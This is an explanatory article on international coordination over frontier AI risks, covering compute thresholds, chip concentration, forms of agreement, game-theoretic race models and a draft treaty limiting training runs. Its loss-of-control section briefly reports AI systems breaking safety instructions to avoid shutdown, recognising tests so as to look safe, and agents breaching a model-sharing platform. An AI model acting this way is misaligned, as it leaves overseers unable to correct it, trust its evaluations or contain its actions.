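# International coordination on risks from the largest AI models: treaties, technical standards and shared principles

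## Who builds the largest AI models, and what states could agree on

International coordination on frontier artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by governments, companies and researchers to manage the risks of the most capable AI models across borders. They have proposed three kinds of instrument: treaties, which bind the states that join them; technical standards, which specify how to build, test or manage a system; and shared principles, which state intentions but bind no one. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the leading models that these instruments would govern, but the harms could occur in any country.

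### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and usually also one of the most expensive to train. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, whereas a narrow system might only read mammograms. Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report is the first assessment by the panel, a 40-member scientific body that the General Assembly set up in 2025.

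A law needs something steadier than "most capable", and legislators have often settled on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total, like the distance a car has driven, and not a speed. The research group Epoch AI converts it into chip time and money with a simple formula:

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of that peak achieved × 3,600)

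The computing cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that peak and rent for $2 an hour (both figures are illustrative), a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips. It costs about $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

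The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It sets the threshold for models that pose "systemic risks" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute suits this purpose because it tracks performance on tests reasonably well and developers can estimate it before training starts. But training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI warns that regulators must either keep raising any fixed threshold or cope with a growing number of models above it. Its extrapolation gives about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

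Small models can also do better than their size suggests. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This limited comparison shows why a compute threshold can miss a capable model. Outsiders also often do not know how much compute was used to train a model. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that when a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI infers compute from the hardware, the budget or even the model's test scores. An estimate based on test scores is of little use to an inspector checking whether a developer exceeded the threshold.

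### Where the computing power is

According to the United Nations panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China 15% and all other countries together 10%. Epoch AI gives the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025, so the panel's figures were already a year old when it published them. Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to track the chips themselves, and estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The first estimate of China's share is one and a half times the second, but both put the United States well ahead of China.

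Model production is spread more evenly across countries than computing power. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China produced more than half as many notable models as the United States with perhaps a fifth of the computing power. However, "notable" is a loose category that includes influential models as well as the most capable ones. Private companies made 91% of all the notable models.

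High spending requirements, a concentrated chip supply chain and export controls limit how many companies can build the largest AI models. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. A single firm holds 80% or more of the world market in each of three steps of the supply chain: ASML of the Netherlands in the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan in making the most advanced chips, and Nvidia of the United States in designing AI chips. Chinese developers also face American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined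 AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Owning chips and training frontier models are separate businesses, however. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they rent much of it out. Analysts measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit. Of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by then, Epoch AI tentatively attributes 1.7 million to OpenAI, a million or more to Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 to xAI. These three and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta are the five developers with the most compute, but together they probably used less than half of the world's working supply. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller models and much else. A limit on frontier training would therefore leave most AI computing unaffected, but inspectors would have to distinguish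 frontier training from other uses inside similar buildings. Drafters would also have to specify whether the rule applies to the owner of the chips or to the tenant. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI.

This concentration is attractive for diplomacy because two governments have authority over nearly every frontier developer, but it also leaves other countries dependent. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and cites a count of 118 countries that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

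### Risks that cross borders

The evidence is strongest for misuse in cyberattacks. In spring 2026, preview models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets. Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 as its developers used such models. This work was defensive, but finding a flaw to exploit takes the same skill as finding one to fix, and the same software runs in every country.

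Evidence on biological attack is thinner. The UN panel says only that recent evaluations point to possible help for private actors in spreading biological threats. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's summary of the scientific assessment of the same name, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Those are mostly specialised tools rather than frontier models, and potential for misuse is far short of producing a weapon. The risk is international because the worst case is an epidemic that spreads across borders.

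Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues a course its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring. The panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. Laboratory experiments use contrived situations and are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. But AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, already work over the open internet, where their actions can reach computers far from their operator. This happened in 2026, when AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

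Competition makes all of these dangers harder to manage. Testing takes time, so a developer that expects a rival to skip tests has a reason to shorten its own, though the strength of that reason depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but that they move those thresholds as the race intensifies. The UN panel applies the phrase "race to the bottom" to countries as well as companies.

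The United States could not deal with these risks alone. Three-quarters of the large clusters are on its soil, so an American law would reach further than any other country's, but it would not cover Chinese developers. They could use the pause to catch up, and fear of that gives Washington a reason not to pass such a law. Models also cross borders. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download the model, retrain it to remove the safeguards and run it out of the developer's sight, and no one can recall the copies.

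Hardware also gets past export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025; the median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Chinese customers can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit. The European Union has taken a different approach and attaches obligations to any model that a company offers on its market, wherever the company is based. This gives it leverage over foreign developers who want European customers, but much less over those who stay out of Europe, whose models can still do damage there.

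### Treaties, technical standards and shared principles

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, whether it is called a treaty, convention, protocol or pact. A technical standard is an agreed, documented specification of how to build, test, measure or manage something, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Shared principles are non-binding statements by governments or companies about what they intend or expect.

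| | Treaty | Technical standard | Shared principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | States negotiate it and then ratify it | Experts, many of them from companies, draft it in a standards body | Governments or companies issue them, often at a summit |
| Does it bind? | Yes, but only the states that join | Only where a law or contract requires it | No |
| Whom it addresses | States, which must then regulate their companies | Mainly companies and testing laboratories | Whoever endorses them |
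| How it changes | By amendment, which as a rule binds only the states that accept it | The standards body publishes a revision; no parliament has to ratify it | The endorsers issue a new text or let the old one lapse |
| What happens when someone breaks it | Other parties can protest, use any dispute procedure in the treaty and, after a serious breach, suspend their own duties | A company can lose a certificate or a contract; a regulator can act if the law requires the standard | Public criticism |

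A treaty applies to a company like OpenAI only indirectly, through the laws a state promises to pass. If its parliament never passes them, the state is in breach, but the company may have done nothing illegal. Companies can, by contrast, adopt technical standards without government involvement, and their engineers often sit on the committees that write them, such as the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The United Nations panel classes technical standards as "soft law", along with codes of ethics and voluntary company commitments, and recommends combining soft law with binding legislation. It also complains that the effects of governance instruments of every kind are rarely measured.

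Whether a text is binding does not determine how precise it is, though people often assume it does. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a treaty, but according to The Korea Times article, it set no limits on the chemicals that destroy ozone. It provided common definitions and a forum for comparing data. The limits came two years later in the Montreal Protocol, which was both binding and precise. A voluntary standard for measuring the strength of a steel cable, by contrast, may specify the room temperature and the pulling speed without requiring anyone to test a cable.

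### One testing rule, written three ways

Any of the three instruments could include a requirement for independent testing before release. The UN panel says that frontier developers currently design most of the safety tests they must pass, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. The wordings below are illustrative.

As a principle: "Developers of the most capable AI models should let independent experts test them for serious risks before release."

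A technical standard could read, "Before release, an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer shall run the cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests in Annex A on the final version of the model, both with and without its safeguards, and record the settings, results and margins of error on the form in Annex B."

A treaty article could read: "Each Party shall prohibit developers within its jurisdiction from releasing an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until an independent evaluator accredited by that Party has tested the model under Annex I and reported the results to the Party."

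The word "shall" means something different in the standard than in the treaty article. In the standard, it sets out what a company must do to claim that it complies, and a company that makes no such claim can ignore it. In the treaty, it creates a duty that each state owes to the others. The treaty article also contains a number that will become outdated, and changing it may need the consent of governments that took years to agree on the original number.

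Negotiators who could not agree on the number or the tests might settle for a treaty article such as "Each Party shall take appropriate measures to promote independent testing of advanced AI models." The article would be binding, but a government could comply by holding a conference.

All of these versions leave "release" undefined. When developers saw what their 2026 models could do to software, they withheld them from the general public and gave access to selected companies and organisations. Under the principle, each developer would decide for itself whether that counts as a release. A standard or a treaty would need to define the term and specify whether a developer may use an untested model internally, where it can already write code and help build its successor.

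States would also need to define "test" carefully. An evaluator who can only type questions and read the answers would satisfy a principle that only requires testing, but might miss a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test. One promising method reads a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but it requires access to the model's inner workings, which developers guard as trade secrets.

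## When a shared standard is enough and when an agreement needs enforcement

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on whether anyone gains by breaking it. The rule that two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard needs no inspector on board, because a captain who turned to port would risk a collision. A fishing quota does need enforcement, because a crew that exceeds it lands more fish, whether or not the other crews keep to theirs.

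### Coordination and collaboration

The political scientist Arthur Stein built a theory of international agreements on this difference in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). In a coordination problem, states want to avoid the same outcome, such as a collision, though they may disagree about which rule to adopt. Once they adopt one, it is self-enforcing. In a collaboration problem, each state does better by cheating, although all of them would be better off if nobody cheated. The agreement must then include ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. Stein counts a rule as self-enforcing only if a state that breaks it suffers immediately from the breach itself. If a state complies only because it fears what others will do later, it is a collaboration problem. The economist Scott Barrett draws a similar distinction between coordination and mutual restraint in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

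Abbott and Snidal explain in *International "Standards" and International Governance* that texts called "standards" can address different problems. A telephone standard becomes more useful to each company as others adopt it, so companies have good reason to follow it. A standard that limits factory smoke costs the factory money and mostly benefits its neighbours, so the factory has a reason to ignore it.

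Making a text binding does not ensure that states will obey it. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, has authority to apply. They observe that governments often prefer to relax one or more of these features. A treaty may legally require every party to test AI models before release, but if nobody checks the tests, a party can fake them without penalty.

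### Three games with two states

Game theory makes the distinction precise by giving each player a number, or payoff, for each outcome. The illustrative payoffs below show what one of two states receives.

| Outcome | Common test method (state that preferred the other method) | Assurance game | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states keep the rule | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| This state alone breaks it | 0 | 3 | 4 |
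| The other state alone breaks it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both states break it | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, two states want to use each other's safety test results. One prefers method A and the other method B. If they share a method, the state that preferred it gets 3 and the other gets 2; if they use different methods, their results are not comparable and both get 0. The table shows the position of the state that wanted B after the two have agreed on A. It would like both to switch, but if it switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. The states might argue for years over which method to adopt, but neither has to police the other afterwards.

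In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, both states like mutual restraint in AI development best, but a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing is then worth 1 and restraint 0. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability q, its own restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is the better choice when q is above one half. An agreement can help just by showing each state what the other intends. Stein gives extradition treaties as an example of this kind of agreement.

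In the race, the payoffs for mutual restraint and racing alone are swapped, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets more by racing whatever its rival does: 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 from mutual restraint. Exchanging promises does not help, because promises don't change the payoffs.

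### Penalties and delay

A penalty does change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability p, and a state that is caught loses F points. Racing alone is now worth 4 − pF on average, so restraint holds in a single round if

4 − pF ≤ 3, that is, if pF ≥ 1.

A 50% chance of detection requires a penalty of 2, and a 10% chance requires a penalty of 10. If the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is above 1, and everyone who races faces the penalty, restraint is also the better choice when a rival races.

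Someone has to impose the penalty for breaking an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty whose members cannot shut down one another's AI hardware, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most to a state that needs to trade, and Finke doubts whether a state with advanced AI would need to trade with states that lack it. The penalty could therefore be smallest for a state that had gained advanced AI by cheating.

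If the states meet repeatedly, each can punish the other by going back to racing. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. A payoff of 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). A cheat who goes undetected for L rounds gets 4 in each of them, and 1 in every round after that, because both states then race for good. Restraint holds if

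3/(1 − d) ≥ (4 − 4dᴸ + dᴸ)/(1 − d), which simplifies to dᴸ ≥ 1/3.

With d = 0.9, restraint lasts if detection takes up to 10 rounds, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35 and 0.9¹¹ is about 0.31. With d = 0.7, the limit is 3 rounds. If a round is a month, patient governments could rely on inspectors who take up to 10 months to find a hidden training run, while impatient ones would need inspectors to find it within three months.

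### If the winner wins for good, or winning is a disaster

In the repeated game, there is always another round. Stein doubted that this describes international politics, because states can disappear. In Stein's account, leaders who worry about survival treat the game as finite, and because the stakes are so high, they cheat for fear that others will cheat first.

An AI race could end more abruptly. If a cheat can finish before anyone detects it, and no one can ever retake the lead, it gets 4 in every round. That is worth 4/(1 − d), which is more than the 3/(1 − d) from cooperating for any value of d. Valuing the future more does not deter cheating in this case, because the gains from cheating also continue into the future. The agreement therefore has to ensure that cheating is detected before the cheat finishes, and keep cheats from getting far ahead. *International Security Applications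 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accordingly compares agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning.

The payoff of 4 also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Suppose that racing by either state, or by both, brings an expected loss of h to each. Mutual restraint still pays 3, but racing alone pays 4 − h, mutual racing pays 1 − h and restraint alone pays −h. Once h is greater than 1, restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the race becomes an assurance game. A state will show restraint if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is at least 1/h. With h = 2 it needs to be 50% confident, and with h = 5 only 20%. Information about what the rival will do can now largely replace penalties, but states still need that information, because a state that expects its rival to race will suffer the loss anyway and does better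 by racing too.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) presents a "trust dilemma" of this kind. They start from two assumptions that might motivate an American race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and conclude that a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a threshold for when mutual restraint is stable. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, both measured against a world in which no one builds superintelligence, restraint is stable once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. One reader objected that a leader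 who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning very highly. A higher W raises the threshold, which reaches 50% when W equals D.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, any state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. However, the formula contains no term for disaster. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while loss of control lies in the future. That may be how some leaders think, but the result depends on this assumption about their priorities.

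### Formal models of AI races

Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, n teams have abilities drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, runs from 0, for a team that does not care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, the teams settle on

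s = μ/(en), or full safety if this is more than 1.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. If two fully hostile teams know each other's abilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

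In that model a disaster is never worse than defeat by the most hated rival. Models from 2025 and 2026 drop this limit, and mutual restraint can then be stable even between enemies. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that builds it first gets A and the other gets B. A cautious country beats a hasty one with probability x, which is below one half, and haste by either costs both of them c. When its rival is cautious, a country gains

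(0.5 − x)(A − B)

by hurrying. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and in an assurance game if it is above. Mutual haste is stable in both cases, so a high shared risk makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The threat of retaliation can sustain caution if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and, until it does, both players do better when both are cautious than when both rush. The threat weakens as arrival becomes more likely. Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND. In Root's games, sabotage is the equilibrium from the start, and both repetition and the option of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry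 less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate for both countries.

The model by Abraham and colleagues assumes two equally strong countries, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. The paper measures the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assumes that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of catastrophe. Its formulas give two thresholds for equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the harm is below about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other does not. If the loser forfeits only 70% of the prize, the lower threshold falls to 0.8.

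When one country is stronger than the other, the result is what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If the stronger country would win 88% of evenly run races, it pauses whatever its rival does once the cost passes about 1.4, while the weaker one keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Stein had anticipated such lopsided cases, in which the agreement has to restrain one side and reassure the other.

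Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite opinion polls, open letters and the creation of AI safety institutes. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The polls show that the public is worried, but they are weak evidence of what a head of government would give up.

Faster detection does not always help. In *Import AI 468* (2026), Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia of two firms, each unsure whether the other would halt if it did. With little trust, they race until disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Each firm would like to stop second, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. A modest improvement in detection can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, and only a larger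 improvement restores it. Armstrong and colleagues found a different effect, which came from knowing how capable a rival was. Inspectors who reported only whether a state was complying would avoid that problem, though an inspection thorough enough to establish compliance may also reveal capability.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the cost of monitoring and the time available to respond. In its example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to freeze AI capability for three years. Each gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered and 1.0 from an open race. A cheat therefore gains 0.7 over cooperating if it escapes detection, but being caught in time lowers its payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. By the same pF rule, a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, is enough to deter cheating.

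Detecting a secret programme "in time" means detecting it before the follower catches up, which becomes harder as the freeze goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the freeze, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 if it started after two. Both states need more monitoring as this time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement is also ruled out from the start if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

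These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence of how governments value the outcomes, and treats being overtaken during the freeze as a strategic defeat. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that observes the freeze for all three years while the follower cheats still reaches the final level of capability first after restarting. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use a temporary lead.

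Gan also finds that extreme danger can undermine the threat of retaliation, even as it strengthens the case for mutual restraint. If a race between two countries is much more dangerous than a secret advance by one, the victim may prefer to keep waiting, and a country that knows this can cheat without fearing retaliation. In Gan's scenario with an 80% risk of catastrophe from racing, the threat to restart is not credible until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Cooperation in that scenario is sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

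### Which game each task resembles

Agreeing on how to test models is closest to a coordination problem, because a laboratory that measures cyber skills differently from everyone else mainly makes its own results harder to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both benefit from sharing tests and safeguards, and that the next breakthrough could come from either country. A duty to test before release is a collaboration problem. If a failed test keeps a model off the market, each government will favour a pass mark that its own companies can meet. A developer in a race also has a reason to cut its tests short. Rivals could also learn about dangerous capabilities from some tests, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that cooperation between rivals carries risks.

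Incident report formats are even easier to agree on. If two countries use the same fields for the date, the system and the harm, they can combine their records, and neither gains by renaming a field. Stein remarks that some standards, such as a common calendar, may not involve a dilemma at all. Getting incidents reported is harder, because a country or company that reports one is embarrassed and may be sued, while everyone else learns from it, and a common format does not remove that reason to hide incidents.

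It is harder to say whether protecting model weights from theft requires a shared standard or an enforced agreement. Developers already want to protect their most valuable asset, and governments want to keep it from rivals. The think tank IFP recommends American guidelines against the theft of weights and does not list them under international cooperation. On this view, a published security standard would be enough. But a developer bears only part of the damage if a thief removes the safeguards and uses the model against hospitals abroad, so it may spend too little on protection. Because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy, Barrett would call this a weakest-link problem, like the eradication of smallpox, where one country with remaining cases could reinfect the others.

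Rivals also have conflicting interests in security. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's knowledge reaches the follower gives the leader 2.9 more months before the follower could catch up. If the leader spends that time on a longer pause, the global risk of catastrophe falls by 11 percentage points. The leader would welcome tighter security, but the follower would lose its main source of progress. Shared guidance on locks and access controls can work as a standard, but a promise by intelligence services not to steal each other's models is a collaboration problem and needs a way to detect and penalize violations.

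Which game describes the race matters most for limits on training, because they affect the race most directly. If both governments believe that winning would probably be a disaster, inspections that show compliance may be enough. If either believes it could win safely, the agreement also needs a penalty for violations and a way to detect them early enough to prevent a decisive lead. Neither government can be sure what the other believes, because one that planned to cheat would also claim to fear losing control.

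Heavy monitoring guards against the worst case, but it can prevent an agreement altogether. In Gan's analysis, states refuse to join when the burdens outweigh the benefits. Gan also cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can threaten a state's security. Finke's nuclear comparison is somewhat encouraging because governments that thought nuclear war an unacceptable danger accepted international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as too costly or intrusive.

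## Draft treaties: what they would forbid, who would run them and how they would end

The most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its 15 articles would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the text soon, and they call its numbers guesses, but it includes limits, deadlines and voting rules that most other proposals leave open.

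In Article I, each state promises not to develop superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances toward it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so under the draft anyone who trains a model beyond the treaty's numerical limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban would depend mainly on those limits.

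### A council of two

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body, which would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Every Council decision would need consensus, and either member could veto the technical body. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

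Other states would have little say. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the Council agreed on it. India or France would therefore accept limits that two other governments could rewrite. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it can act quickly and no treaty would work without these two countries. They leave room for more members and suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

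The consensus rule causes more trouble when a Council member is the suspect. A party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, and the accused state then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for an accused member, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. That would help each side detect cheating, but the Council still could not formally find either country in breach without its consent. Compliance between the two states most able to break the treaty would depend on the threat of retaliation, much as in the repeated game.

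### The limits on training

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A developer seeking approval must submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both agree in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying results. It can also allow exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

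These limits are far below the frontier. At the illustrative chip price and efficiency used earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million and 10²² FLOP about $14,000. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download the weights of many of these, so the draft assumes that people will keep using them. To stop people from making the models much better, it would separately ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

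Other proposals set different limits. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an earlier moratorium with a limit of 10²¹ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this and similar proposals and finds limits as high as 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that the campaign group PauseAI prefers. The highest limit is 10,000 times the lowest. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so the choice mostly reflects how cautious each proposal's backers think governments should be.

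A limit on training works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The MIRI draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site, open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The figure comes from the time a hidden cluster would need. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen chips then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second, and

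10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters and the date, from the draft's appendix, by which authorities are expected to have found clusters above each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) | Authorities find larger clusters by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |
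| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. They estimate that 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, and that 1,000 chips would reach the ban in under 12 days. On either set of assumptions, someone with 16 hidden chips could pass the approval threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the ban, while someone with 1,000 could reach it within a month.

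Under the search schedule, the authorities would have until day 10 to find a hidden cluster of 9,000 chips, which could finish a banned run in just over three days. Article V gives states 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared sites, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. Owners could also evade the rule by splitting a large cluster into groups of 16. The draft bans them from linking such groups or moving the groups between sites to avoid monitoring, but the authorities would have to detect violations.

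### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Better training methods would erode all of these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one to give the same protection. After five years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

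Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise them every couple of months. But a threshold that keeps falling would eventually apply to home computers, and Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring those would be practical and think it would be wrong. They propose restricting research instead. Article VIII covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban, and states could not fund, publish or teach banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal.

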